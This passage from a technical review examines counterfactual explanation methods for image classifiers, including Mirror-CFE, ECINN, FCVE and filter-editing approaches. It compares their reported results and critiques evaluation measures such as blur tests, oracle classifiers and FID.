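|x_k − x_t| / |x_s − x_k| ≈ ‖z_k − z_t‖ / ‖z_s − z_k‖

Here x_s is the original image and z_s is its feature vector. Suppose the edited vector is at a distance of 2 from z_s and 4 from the target image's feature vector. If the decoded image differs from the target image by 0.30 per pixel, it should differ from the original by about half as much, 0.15. Chowdhury and colleagues allow a deviation of 20%, so anything from 0.12 to 0.18 incurs no loss. The loss penalises a near-copy that differs from the original by 0.01 for changing too little. Before the midpoint, a matching rule uses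 real images of the source class.

The measured benefit of the triangulation loss is small. On images of clothing at k = 1, the classifier assigned 97.1% of the decoded images to the target class without the loss and 94.9% with it. After blurring, it assigned 92.1% without the loss and 96.0% with it. For earlier points on the path, removing the loss made almost no difference. These comparisons remove the loss entirely, so they do not show how much better it is than the penalty it replaced.

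On larger images, decoding the last layer alone gave blurry or artificial results. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore added skip connections, which pass features from the classifier's earlier layers straight to the decoder. These features carry fine detail that the feature vector lacks, but they also let the decoder reproduce the original image without the edit. To control the skip connections, one component edits the early features by combining them with the edited last-layer maps, and another builds a mask from the heat maps of the source and target classes. The decoder receives the edited early features inside the mask and the original ones outside it. The mask grows as k increases.

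Tests on faces show that both components matter. With uncontrolled skip connections, only 3% of the decoded images reached the target class. With edited features but no mask, 78% did, but the changes spread over the whole picture. With the full design, 94% did, and the changes were much smaller. Because of the mask, however, a localised change is partly a product of the design. If the classifier used something outside the areas highlighted by the heat maps, this decoder would be unlikely to show it.

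### Mirror-CFE's results

Chowdhury and colleagues tested ResNet classifiers on four kinds of image: handwritten digits (MNIST, 99% accuracy), clothing (Fashion-MNIST, 94%), microscope images of blood cells (99%), and celebrity faces (CelebA-HQ, 84%). Each edit moved a feature vector between two classes, such as 4 and 9, coat and shirt, or a closed and a slightly open mouth. The blood cell classes were lymphocytes (white blood cells) and erythroblasts (immature red blood cells).

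C3LT, which edits the internal code of an image generator, was the strongest of the five competing methods. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), it has to learn different transformations for each pair of classes, and a separate encoder limits how well it can reproduce the original image.

In the table, validity is the share of decoded images that the classifier assigns to the target class. Pixel change is the average difference from the original. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower FID is better, but the values are not comparable across all the datasets. "First flip" is the first image along the path that the classifier assigns to the target class.

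| Images | Method | Validity | Validity after blurring | Pixel change | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 8.95 |
| Digits | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 3.25 |
| Digits | Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 3.20 |
| Clothing | C3LT | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 11.55 |
| Clothing | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 2.80 |
| Clothing | Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 4.40 |
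| Blood cells | C3LT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 96.03 |
| Blood cells | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 86.02 |
| Blood cells | Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 132.93 |
| Faces | C3LT | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 35.28 |
| Faces | Mirror-CFE, first flip | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 8.78 |
| Faces | Mirror-CFE, k = 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 8.97 |

Mirror-CFE's images usually stayed closer to the original and survived blurring about as well or better. C3LT was slightly better at flipping the face classifier's decision, but its images did not always preserve the person's identity. The table's validity figure for clothing at k = 1 is doubtful because the paper's main comparison gives 0.99, while its test of the triangulation loss gives 0.949 for what appears to be the same setting.

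Chowdhury and colleagues also measured how well the decoded images matched the edit. The probability of the target class differed from the intended one by 1.4 percentage points for digits, 2.4 for clothing and 1.5 for blood cells. This control over the classifier's output is impressive, but the training losses reward it.

Some of the pictures are informative. When the classifier had misread a 4 as a 9, moving the features back towards 4 bent the top of the digit upwards at around k = 0.8, and the classifier's confidence rose sharply. In another case, the classifier had mistaken a checked coat for a shirt, and the edit removed the checks. Many shirts in the dataset are checked, so the classifier may be using checks as a shortcut for recognizing shirts. Adding checks to other coats and running the classifier on them would test this directly.

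### The blur test

Chowdhury and colleagues use a blur test to check for adversarial examples. They apply a Gaussian blur to each decoded image and classify it again. If the decision depended on fine noise, blurring should remove it and the image should lose its new class. On digits, for example, blurring reduced the share of images classified as the target class from 100% to 61% for ExpGAN, another method based on a generator.

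But passing the test does not show that an image has changed in a visible, meaningful way. Chowdhury and colleagues inspected seven examples by eye and called three of the first-flip images adversarial: a coat turned into a shirt, a sneaker turned into a boot, and a lymphocyte turned into an erythroblast. Yet first-flip images of clothing and blood cells scored 0.99 after blurring, averaged over many images. These three could be exceptions, but that would be odd, because they are most of the first-flip images inspected from those two datasets.

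The competing methods provide stronger evidence against the test. One of them, PGD, is a standard way of making adversarial examples, and its images showed overlaid noise. After blurring, PGD still scored 0.88 on clothing and 0.99 on blood cells, so on blood cells the test failed to detect even a deliberate attack. This is probably because changes can be smooth enough to survive blurring but still too faint or strange for people to interpret.

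Blurring alone can also move images into the target class. For REVISE, a method that searches a generator's code, blurring raised the share of images in the target class from 2% to 15% for digits and from 11% to 37% for blood cells. Blurring the unedited photographs would be a useful control for any blur test because it would show how large this effect is.

An adversarial first flip isn't necessarily a decoder error. If the whole classifier changes its decision, the image correctly shows that a very small change is enough, though it doesn't show a feature that a person could name. The changes in the inspected examples became visible as k increased, but the images at larger k lie further beyond the boundary and may include changes that weren't needed to flip the decision.

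### An invertible network as classifier and decoder

*Efficient Counterfactuals from Invertible Neural Networks* (ECINN) avoids training a decoder by using a classifier that can run backwards. An invertible network consists of layers that can each be undone exactly. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, u and v, keeps u, and replaces v with v + g(u), where g can be any network. Subtracting g(u) recovers v, so g never has to run in reverse. For example, if u = 2, v = 3 and g(u) = u², the output is (2, 7), and 7 − 4 gives back the 3.

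An invertible network produces a feature vector with as many numbers as the image and loses no information, so each feature vector z = f(x) corresponds to exactly one image, f⁻¹(z). An ordinary decoder has to fill in details that are missing from the features.

To classify, the network assigns each class y a mean vector μ_y and models the features of that class as a cloud around it, with the same spread in every direction. If all classes are equally common, then

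log p(y | x) = −½‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + constant

where the constant is the same for every class. The prediction is the class with the nearest mean. Between a predicted class p and a target class q, the boundary is again flat, with w = μ_q − μ_p and b = −½(μ_p + μ_q)ᵀw.

The edit does not use w itself. The method averages the feature vectors of all training images that the classifier assigns to p, does the same for q, and takes the difference Δ between the two averages. The counterfactual image is

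x̂ = f⁻¹(f(x) + αΔ)

*ECINN* uses two values of α, each of which gives an image. The first, α₀ = −(wᵀz + b)/(wᵀΔ), leads exactly to the boundary and produces a "tipping-point" counterfactual. If Δ were parallel to w, this would be the shortest edit that reaches the boundary. The second, α₁ = α₀ + 0.8(1 − α₀), is meant to go further and produce a "convincing" counterfactual. The rule for α₁ is a heuristic. If an image lies so far inside its own class that α₀ exceeds 1, then α₁ is smaller than α₀ and the edit stops short of the boundary. In practice, the convincing images did reach the target class. An earlier version of *ECINN* used α₁ = 0.8 + α₀/2, which usually goes further. For α₀ = 0.5, it gives 1.05 instead of 0.9.

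Because the inverse is exact, re-encoding the decoded image returns the edited vector, apart from rounding and any clipping of pixel values. An edit that changes the predicted class in feature space therefore also changes it for the decoded image. This is an advantage over Mirror-CFE, whose decoder has to learn to do this. The decoded image may still look unrealistic, because the inverse returns an image for every vector, including vectors unlike those of any photograph.

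Averaging should cancel out properties unrelated to the class, such as the background, but it doesn't cancel out properties that tend to accompany the class. If smiling people in the training data wore more makeup, Δ would probably include makeup. That need not be a mistake in the explanation, because this kind of classifier's decision depends on the class means, which are likely to contain the same difference. But if Δ and w differ, the edit can include changes that don't affect the decision.

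### What ECINN found

The cleanest test used FakeMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with random new labels, each encoded by a single white pixel in a strip of ten at the top left. Because only the pixel indicates the label, a good counterfactual should move it and leave the digit unchanged. The convincing images in *ECINN* did this. In the tipping-point images the white pixel vanished, which makes sense for an image that is equally likely to belong to either class.

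On ordinary handwritten digits, the method turned a 3 into each of the other nine digits. Many of the images decoded at the point where the classifier's decision changed looked ambiguous even to a person. Edits that turned 4s into 9s preserved the thickness and slant of the strokes. An edit took 0.0025 seconds on average, compared with 21.64 seconds for the search by Wachter and colleagues and 16.85 seconds for a later search guided by class prototypes.

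Faces were harder to edit. Adding or removing a smile left hair, skin colour and background looking much the same, but the method struggled to open and close mouths, and some images contained artifacts. The classifier was nearly certain of the target class in every displayed case, so its confidence did not indicate image quality. *ECINN* attributes these problems to the small size of the networks, which had about 40 million parameters, and predicts that about 200 million would help, but does not test this.

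The earlier version of *ECINN* also makes a heat map by subtracting the original image from the counterfactual, which is produced by the classifier's own inverse. For a classifier trained to detect lipstick, the map covered the whole face and was almost identical to the map for a heavy makeup classifier. The lipstick classifier had apparently learned to detect makeup in general.

The main limit is that the classifier has to be invertible from the start. The method cannot explain an existing ResNet, and training an invertible network on the same labels produces a different classifier, which may rely on other features. The invertible network had similar accuracy to a conventional one in these tests, with error rates of 7.42% against 6.62% for smiles and 4.87% against 5.70% for lipstick. Giving more weight to classification during training improves accuracy but makes the counterfactual images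 worse.

### Work after ECINN

The same three researchers, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, then found in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) that several common measures for scoring counterfactual images favour tiny, adversarial-like changes. In one example, they compared two attempts to turn a 7 into a 9, and the image that still looked like a 7 scored about ten times better on pixel distance.

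They proposed giving the counterfactual to a second classifier, which they call an oracle. Adversarial changes often work only on the network they were made for, so they should be less likely to fool a second one. On digits, the oracle agreed with the explained classifier on 93% of the images from the invertible network and 73% of those from Wachter and colleagues' search. For makeup on faces, the figures were 90% and 83%. The two methods explained different classifiers, so these differences are not purely due to the methods.

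The oracle is probably a better check than blurring, but it has a serious drawback. Suppose a classifier recognises freight cars by their rails, and an accurate counterfactual adds only rails. A second classifier without this shortcut will disagree, so the image will get a bad score for correctly revealing the flaw. Agreement shows that a change matters to both classifiers, but the user may be looking for a fault in just one. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also recommends oracles. With one network as the oracle, its scores were only 0.32 for counterfactuals of AlexNet and 0.29 for those of ConvNeXt, which shows how often classifiers can disagree.

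Hvilshøj and colleagues also used separate classifiers to look for side effects. When they used the invertible network to edit makeup, the predictions for lipstick and attractiveness changed considerably, while those for smiling and high cheekbones changed less. This method could reveal that a decoder adds unrequested features, if someone has labelled those features.

*CeFlow* (2023) applied the shift between class means to tabular data. For images, Haselhoff and colleagues kept a single model that both classifies and decodes, but gave up exact inversion. Their model compresses an image into a small code, classifies the code by its distance from class means, and decodes it with a trained network. They compute the edit with the formula for a requested margin, using the classifier's actual weights instead of averages computed afterwards. An extra loss penalises any difference between the requested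 code and the code obtained by re-encoding the edited image.

To test this, they requested target probabilities from 5% to 95% and compared them with the classifier's output for the decoded images. On digits, the correlation was 0.95 for their edit and 0.93 for an edit based on class averages, as in *ECINN*. On faces, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.72, though the class-average result varied a lot between training runs. They ran both edits in their own model, so the comparison measures the effect of the choice of direction, not the benefit of an exact inverse.

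An alternative to taking the shortest route across the boundary is to move the feature vector towards the mean of the target class. For a smile classifier, the mean faces looked female, which suggested a gender bias that the shortest edits had not shown. The evidence for this bias is thin, because accuracy was 91.1% for women and 89.9% for men, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4 points for men across training runs. Still, the example shows a weakness of the shortest edits, which stay close to one photograph and so can miss a general pattern in what the classifier has learned.

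In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object to stopping at the boundary for another reason: the learned boundary may be in the wrong place, so an image just beyond it may not really belong to the target class. They trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of the available data, then added counterfactual images labelled with their target classes. Adding all the images from just past the boundary lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.7%, while adding images pushed further into the target class raised it to 82.4%.

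The result supports moving features further past the boundary when the aim is to make training data. When the aim is to explain a classifier, the user needs to see if the boundary is misplaced, and an image pushed well beyond it could hide the error. The images that go further, which Cao and colleagues call "reliable", are reliable as examples of the target class but not necessarily faithful to the classifier.

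Their method and two others from 2026 keep the classifier separate from the image generator. Sevellec and colleagues train a network to gradually transform an image's pixels into those of an image from another class. During training, they use a separate encoder to pair each image with a similar one from the target class, and the classifier to steer the result towards that class. *CLEAR* (2026) starts from a partly noised code of the original image and generates the new one with feedback from a frozen classifier. Both can explain classifiers that were not designed to be invertible, but neither runs the classifier backwards, so false completion remains possible.

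## Changing a few filters of a convolutional network

The shortest edit across a decision boundary usually changes almost every unit slightly, so it is hard to describe. An edit to a dozen filters is easier to inspect, because a person can look up which parts of which photographs activate each filter. Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025), in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, train a small network to choose which filters to edit. FCVE, which turned the handwritten 7 into a 9, adds a decoder to their method, which dates from 2022.

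### Sufficient and decision-changing filters

The method picks two sets of filters for an image. The first is enough for the classifier to keep its decision when all the other filters are set to zero. The second contains filters that, when increased, make the classifier choose a particular other class. Tariq and colleagues call these sets "minimum correct" and "minimum incorrect".

Both sets act on the pooled feature vector z, which has one number per filter. A mask q multiplies z to keep only the sufficient filters, and a list of amounts r raises the decision-changing ones:

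z_keep = z ⊙ q, with q = T(sigmoid(Az + a))

z′ = z + r, with r = max(0, Bz + c)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and A, B, a and c are the numbers that training adjusts. The sigmoid function maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and T sets every entry below 0.5 to zero. During training, the remaining entries lie between 0.5 and 1. Afterwards, Tariq and colleagues round them up to 1, so that the mask only switches filters on or off.

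In the toy head from the first section, the top bar unit is sufficient because "7" scores 2.0 and "9" scores 0.4 with the other two units at zero. The loop unit is decision-changing because raising it by more than 0.24 turns the 7 into a 9. Lowering the top bar unit would also produce a 9, but this method can't find that edit because the amounts in r are never negative. It can therefore reveal only features whose absence kept an image out of a class.

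### Training the prediction network

The prediction network is a single layer on top of the frozen classifier. With 512 filters it has 262,656 adjustable numbers. Tariq and colleagues train one such network for each class they want to explain and each kind of filter set. For the sufficient filters of class s, training minimises

CE(z ⊙ q, s) + λ Σ q_k − Σ q_k z_k W_ks

Here CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the head gives class s a high probability. The middle term penalises large sets. The last term rewards filters that add a lot to the score of s, where W_ks is the head's weight from filter k to class s. The printed version of this term has an extra minus sign, evidently a slip, and takes the absolute value of each contribution. If the code takes the absolute value too, the term also rewards filters that lower the score of s a lot.

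For the decision-changing filters and a target class t, the loss is simpler:

CE(z + r, t) + λ Σ r_k

Neither loss makes the edit stop at the decision boundary. In the toy head, with λ = 1, the second loss is lowest when the loop unit rises by 0.40, which gives "9" a probability of 60%. With λ = 0.1, the best increase is 1.51, which gives a probability of 96%. With any λ above about 1.61, the best choice is to add nothing, which leaves the image classified as a 7. The size of the "minimum" edit therefore depends partly on the λ the researcher chooses.

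The same is true of the number of filters. For the red-winged blackbird, a black bird with a red patch on each wing, raising λ from 1 to 4 cut the average sufficient set on test photographs from 21.9 filters to 11.4 and made the resulting predictions less confident. The "minimum" set also may not be the smallest that would work for a given image, because the network predicts every set using one rule learned for all images, and nothing checks whether a smaller set would have been enough.

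### What the bird experiments found

Tariq and colleagues explained a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which they had trained to recognise 200 bird species. It classified 99.0% of the training photographs correctly but only 69.5% of the test photographs.

For one test photograph, the classifier gave "red-winged blackbird" a probability of 99.9%. With only 13 of the 512 filters active, the probability was still 99.8%. Two of the three strongest filters responded around the red wing patch and the third to the belly. The prediction network changed the decision to "bronzed cowbird" by making several other filters more active. One of these responded most to the cowbird's red eye, another to the bluish tinge on its wings, and a third to the black neck, which both species have.

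After this edit, the head gave "bronzed cowbird" a probability of 99.9%, which means the cowbird's score was roughly seven points or more above the blackbird's. A tie would have been enough to reach the boundary, so the edit went far past the minimum needed, although Tariq and colleagues describe the amounts as that minimum.

They then painted the suggested features into the photograph and ran the whole classifier on it. A red eye alone did not change the decision, but a bluish patch on the wing changed it to cowbird with a probability of 53%, and both changes together raised this to 82%. This test is more convincing because it involves no decoder, so there is no doubt about what changed in the image. It used only one photograph, though, and a patch of another colour would have been a useful control, because covering part of a blackbird's wing might lower the blackbird score whatever the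 colour.

In a second case, the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a Myrtle warbler, a small songbird, with a probability of 92%. The most active of the sufficient filters responded to branches in the background, as it did in photographs of Myrtle warblers. The decision-changing filters for the correct species pointed to a red wing patch, but this bird's patch was orange. Painting it red made the classifier choose the correct species with a probability of 96%.

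Tariq and colleagues blame the mistake on both the branches and the missing red, but their experiment supports only the missing red as a cause. The branches were still there when the classifier got the answer right, and nobody tried removing them. The branches look like a shortcut, which would be easy to test by editing them out of the photograph.

Keeping a decision with 13 filters does not prove that those filters produced it, because the mask can also create a decision. If the toy head keeps only the loop unit, "7" scores −0.4 and "9" scores 0.6, so the 7 is classified as a 9 even though the mask only removed the evidence for 7 and added nothing.

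The same thing happened with the birds when Tariq and colleagues ran the blackbird network on all 5,794 test photographs. Its masks made the classifier label 99.1% of them as red-winged blackbirds, though only 30 (0.5%) show that species. Since a small set of filters that yields "red-winged blackbird" exists for nearly any bird, finding one for a real blackbird does little to explain why the classifier gave that answer.

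The names of the features are also less certain than they look. Filter 158 stands for the bluish wing in the explanation of the blackbird photograph, but for the eye in that of a cowbird photograph. The filter may well respond to both, in which case raising it does not add just one nameable feature.

Tariq and colleagues asked 30 non-experts and 10 experts who regularly train such networks to rate the explanations against Grad-CAM's heat maps. Both groups found the explanations more understandable on average, with the experts rating them 4.5 against 3.7 and the non-experts 3.9 against 3.7. (The stated scale runs from 0 to 4, which cannot be right, since one average is above 4.) Such ratings measure whether an explanation satisfies people, which a wrong explanation can also do.

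### The filter-disabling test

The main quantitative evidence comes from switching filters off. For each of five species, Tariq and colleagues collected the sufficient filters the prediction network chose across that species' test photographs. They set all of these filters to zero and measured recall, the share of the species' photographs that the classifier still identified correctly. For comparison, they disabled about 40 filters at random.

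| Species | Recall before | Recall, chosen filters disabled | Recall, random filters disabled | Accuracy on all species, chosen filters disabled (69.5% before) | Number of chosen filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |
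| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |

Recall collapsed for every species, while overall accuracy fell by about 2 points for four species and 3.5 for the redstart. Tariq and colleagues conclude that the chosen filters represent features exclusive to each species.

The effect was much larger for blackbirds than for other birds, but "exclusive" is too strong. The classifier went from recognising 28 of the 30 blackbirds to recognising 9, a 63-point drop in recall. Overall accuracy fell from 69.5% to 67.6%, which amounts to about 110 fewer correct answers. Roughly 90 of those were for other birds, whose combined accuracy fell by about 1.6 points. Filter 147, which was in the sufficient set of nearly every blackbird photograph, also appears in the explanation of a cowbird, this time for the head and beak.

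Disabling random filters had little effect except on the Myrtle warbler, whose recall dropped by 13 points. But random filters are a weak comparison, because many of them will be barely active for the species, and setting a value near zero to zero changes almost nothing. With a linear head, disabling filter k lowers the score of class s by exactly z_k W_ks, and the training loss favors filters for which this product is large. Training therefore comes close to directly selecting filters whose removal causes a big drop in recall. A stronger comparison would disable the filters with the largest average product, which can be calculated without a prediction network. If recall fell just as far, the network would not be improving the choice of filters.

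The test shows that the classifier needs at least some of the 31 filters to recognise many blackbird photographs, but not which ones. Because it covers the species as a whole, it also doesn't show that the decision on a particular photograph depends on the dozen or so filters predicted for it. The classifier still recognised nine blackbirds with all 31 filters disabled, so none of the filters was necessary for those. To test a single photograph, one would have to disable the filters predicted for it and see whether the classifier's decision changed.

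The test also covers only the sufficient filters. The decision-changing filters, which produce counterfactuals, were not part of it.

### How FCVE adds a decoder

Tariq and colleagues had to show what a filter means by pointing at the parts of photographs that activate it. Khan and colleagues, whose paper came out in a journal in March 2024, wanted an image of the edit itself. They kept the filter selection and trained a decoder D on the output of the classifier's last convolutional layer, F_conv(x), with the classifier frozen. Training minimises the average of

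|x − D(F_conv(x))|

Under this absolute error, a decoder tends to output, for each pixel, the median of the values consistent with the features. This decoder trains only on unedited features and, unlike Mirror-CFE's, is not rewarded for flipping the classifier's decision. A flip after decoding would therefore be better evidence here than in Mirror-CFE.

To change a 7 into a 9, the method adds the amounts that the prediction network for "9" outputs, and the decoder converts the result into an image. In Khan and colleagues' examples, 7s in several handwriting styles, including some with a bar through the stem, all became recognisable 9s.

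The other digit pairs were 9 to 8, 4 to 9, 5 to 6, 1 to 0 and 6 to 0. In the change from 6 to 0, part of the 6 disappeared, although the decision-changing amounts can only raise filters. This can happen because a filter can respond to an empty area as well as to a stroke, so a raised filter does not necessarily mean that a stroke was added. False completion is a risk here too, because the decoder has trained only on complete digits.

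It is not quite clear which features the decoder receives. In the printed formula for the final image, it receives both filter sets, but the step-by-step procedure tests the mask and the additions separately. The difference can change the result. In the toy head, adding 0.3 to the loop unit produces a 9, but if the mask first removes everything except the top bar, the same addition leaves "7" ahead by 1.70 to 0.85.

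For clothing, Khan and colleagues turned T-shirts into pullovers. The decoded images had long sleeves and lacked the patterns printed on the T-shirts. They take this as a sign that shape matters more than pattern for telling the two classes apart. The sleeves are plausible evidence because something in the edit must have caused them, but the missing patterns are not, since the decoder may lose fine patterns from any garment. Decoding the unedited T-shirts would show whether the patterns disappear even without the edit.

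### FCVE's results

Khan and colleagues compare FCVE with four other methods. ExpGAN and C3LT are generator-based, CEM searches for small pixel changes, and CVE replaces regions of the image until the decision changes. Distance is the average pixel difference from the original image. Lower values are better in every column.

| Method | Distance, digits | Distance, clothing | FID, digits | FID, clothing |
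|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGAN | 0.074 | 0.135 | 41.12 | 76.52 |
| CEM | 0.016 | 0.013 | 50.03 | 96.87 |
| CVE | 0.055 | 0.054 | 47.53 | 83.77 |
| C3LT | 0.072 | 0.116 | 22.83 | 62.31 |
| FCVE | 0.098 | 0.198 | 0.50 | 2.02 |

FCVE has by far the lowest FID and also the largest distance on both datasets. The large distance is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method makes the minimum changes necessary in images. At best, the changes are small in the feature vector. Part of the distance probably comes from the decoder's reconstruction errors rather than the edit. Comparing the image decoded from the edited features with one decoded from the unedited features would remove most of that error.

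FCVE's FID values look too good. The values for the other four methods match those published when C3LT was introduced to the last digit, so Khan and colleagues seem to have copied them and calculated only their own. In that earlier evaluation, real images of the target classes scored 8.37 for digits and 16.26 for clothing. FCVE's scores are many times better, but its images can hardly be closer to real images than other real images are. Khan and colleagues more likely calculated FID differently, in which case the last row of the table is not comparable with the others.

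FID varies greatly with the network that supplies the features and the reference images. Chowdhury and colleagues reported 8.95 for C3LT on digits, where this table has 22.83. Sevellec and colleagues' own method scored 105.7 on digits, the best result in their comparison, and they advise comparing methods only under the same protocol. They also measure FID separately against the target class and the source class. For FCVE, Khan and colleagues at one point describe FID as a comparison with the query images, which are the originals. A low score would then mean that the edited images resemble the originals.

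The table doesn't show how often the classifier assigns the decoded images to the target class, and neither the preprint nor the accepted journal manuscript by Khan and colleagues reports this for FCVE. They show only that the classifier's head changes its answer when given the edited features. The decoded 9s look like 9s, so the classifier would probably accept most of them, but checking would have taken just one extra pass through the network. Sevellec and colleagues report 99.6% for their digits. Without this figure, small distances can also mislead, because an image that barely changes stays close to the original even if the classifier doesn't assign it to the target class. In the evaluation that supplied the four older rows, the classifier assigned only 47% of CEM's digits and 23% of CVE's to the target class.

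As evidence of faithfulness, Khan and colleagues refer readers to the filter-disabling test, but its setup was very different from the one behind the images they present. The test used a different classifier, trained on birds, and no decoder. It also disabled filters sufficient for a prediction, whereas they turn the 7 into a 9 using decision-changing filters.

### The pooling gap

Another problem with FCVE is that its prediction network outputs one amount per filter, to be added after pooling, but its decoder reads the maps from before pooling. Somebody has to decide how to divide each filter's amount among the cells of its map, and better measurements would not solve this problem.

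Suppose a filter's map has 7 by 7 cells, all at zero, and the edit raises the filter's mean to 0.5. The 49 cells must then add up to 24.5. They could all be 0.5, or any one of them could be 24.5 and the rest zero, which makes 50 possible maps. The head gives the same scores for all of them because it receives only the mean, but the decoder receives the whole map, which is different in each case. If the filter responds to red patches, the uniform map corresponds to a faint redness everywhere, and each of the others to an intense red patch in a different place.

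Each of the obvious rules has a problem. Adding the same amount to every cell, as Chowdhury and colleagues do, activates the filter in places where the pattern would never occur, and a decoder trained on real photographs will rarely have encountered such maps. Multiplying the existing map keeps the pattern where it was, but fails when the map is all zeros, which is common when the edit is meant to add a missing feature. Putting the whole change in one cell requires choosing a location, and neither the head nor the prediction network provides one.

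Khan and colleagues do not specify a rule. How much this matters for their results depends on the size of the maps. VGG-16 halves the width and height of the image four times before its last convolutional layers, so a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, fed in at its original size, would end up as a single cell. The mean would then equal the value in that cell, and there would be no gap. There would be a gap if they enlarged the digits first, as people often do with networks designed for photographs, and there would certainly be one for photographs of birds.

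The gap closes if the edit specifies a location. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits features patch by patch, using learned directions instead of single filters. In one example, a network classified a photograph as a driveway with 69% probability. The method first mapped which patches contained road and which contained building. Replacing the road with building in the features changed the answer to an outdoor view of an apartment building (22%), and replacing the building with an airplane changed it to a runway (57%). In both cases, removing the old content without replacing it left the answer unchanged, so the change depended on what replaced it. The example doesn't include a decoder, but a decoder given these features would receive the airplane in specific patches.

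## Changing one unit at a time

The simplest edit changes a single unit. If only one property of the decoded image changes, such as the length of a dog's ears, the unit is easy to describe. This may not be typical, since filter 158 in the bird experiments stood for a bluish wing in one photograph and an eye in another.

### Disentangled and mixed units

A disentangled unit responds to one visual property, while a mixed unit responds to several unrelated ones. One possible cause of mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data. The effect depended on the features being sparse, meaning each was absent from most inputs.

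Suppose a network has two units but needs to represent three features. It represents floppy ears as (1, 0), a short snout as (0, 1) and dark fur as (0.7, 0.7). The first unit is mixed, because both floppy ears and dark fur raise it. A pale dog with floppy ears and a short snout has the vector (1, 1), which is 1.4 times as strong along the dark fur direction as the vector of a dog with only dark fur. If the network detects dark fur by the strength along this direction, it will confuse the two dogs. Sparsity matters because such errors are rare if the features seldom occur together.

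Changing one unit at a time can show that a unit is mixed, but not why. Superposition is one possible cause, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that units can be mixed without it. For example, if a network has only two features and represents them as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), both units are mixed even though there are enough units for both features.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

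Earlier work tested units by switching them off. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used a separate network to mark where 1,825 visual concepts appeared in the photographs, then labelled each of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer with the concept whose location best matched the filter's most active areas.

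The network's filter 150 matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as runways and hangars. A threshold on this filter alone could separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy weights airplane and non-airplane images equally, so guessing scores 50%.

Each filter was set to zero in turn, and the resulting loss of balanced accuracy on the training images showed how much that filter mattered for a class. Groups of filters were then removed, and the network was tested on new images. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

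| Filters kept | Balanced accuracy, ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important filters matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The other classes behaved similarly. On average, removing a class's 20 most important filters reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 points.

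This is better evidence than the bird masks provided. Those masks made the classifier call nearly every bird a red-winged blackbird, but here a network that called every photograph a ski resort would score only 50%. Twenty filters were enough to tell most ski resorts from other scenes.

The labels are less reliable. A filter that responds to something outside the list of concepts gets the nearest label or none, and a filter labelled "snow" may also respond to other things. An image generator can show what changing a unit does without relying on a list of concepts.

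### Linking a classifier to an image generator

Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, decoded the units of a ResNet-50 with StyleGAN-XL, a ready-made generator that can produce images of every ImageNet class. Neither network needed any further training. They trained only a link between them, which converts the classifier's feature vector z into the generator code c:

1. They generated images from known codes and ran the classifier on them.
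2. They kept 5,000 correctly classified images per class and recorded the 2,048 units of each feature vector.
3. They fitted a linear regression, c ≈ Lz + h, where the matrix L and the constants h minimise the squared error in the code.
4. To display an edited vector z′, they calculated Lz′ + h and gave the result to the generator.

The method needs generated images because the correct code for a photograph is unknown. As a check, new generated images were passed through the classifier, the link and the generator, and the results looked very similar to the originals. In the *Supplementary Material*, two small non-linear networks did no better than the regression for ResNet-50 but did better for another classifier, DenseNet-201.

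A linear link can work only if the classifier and the generator organise images in similar ways. Wehrheim and colleagues found that both separated the classes about equally well, and that images close together in one tended to be close in the other. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) also found that some individual units in a generator had activation maps matching those of units in several other vision networks.

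To examine a unit, they took the feature vector of a generated image and changed that unit's value in steps, from the lowest to the highest they had observed for it. They decoded each step into an image to make a short animation, and repeated this for all 2,048 units.

Because the link is linear, adding δ to unit j changes the generator's code by δ times the j-th column of L, whatever the starting image. If the same change to a unit has different visible effects on two images, the difference therefore arises in the generator, not in the classifier or the link.

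The fixed direction also depends on the generated images used for the regression. If a unit responds to short snouts, and short-snouted dogs in those images often have dark fur, the regression may give the unit a direction that also darkens the fur, which is a false completion introduced by the link rather than the generator. The other units can correct for this only if they encode fur colour separately.

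### Measuring what changes in the image

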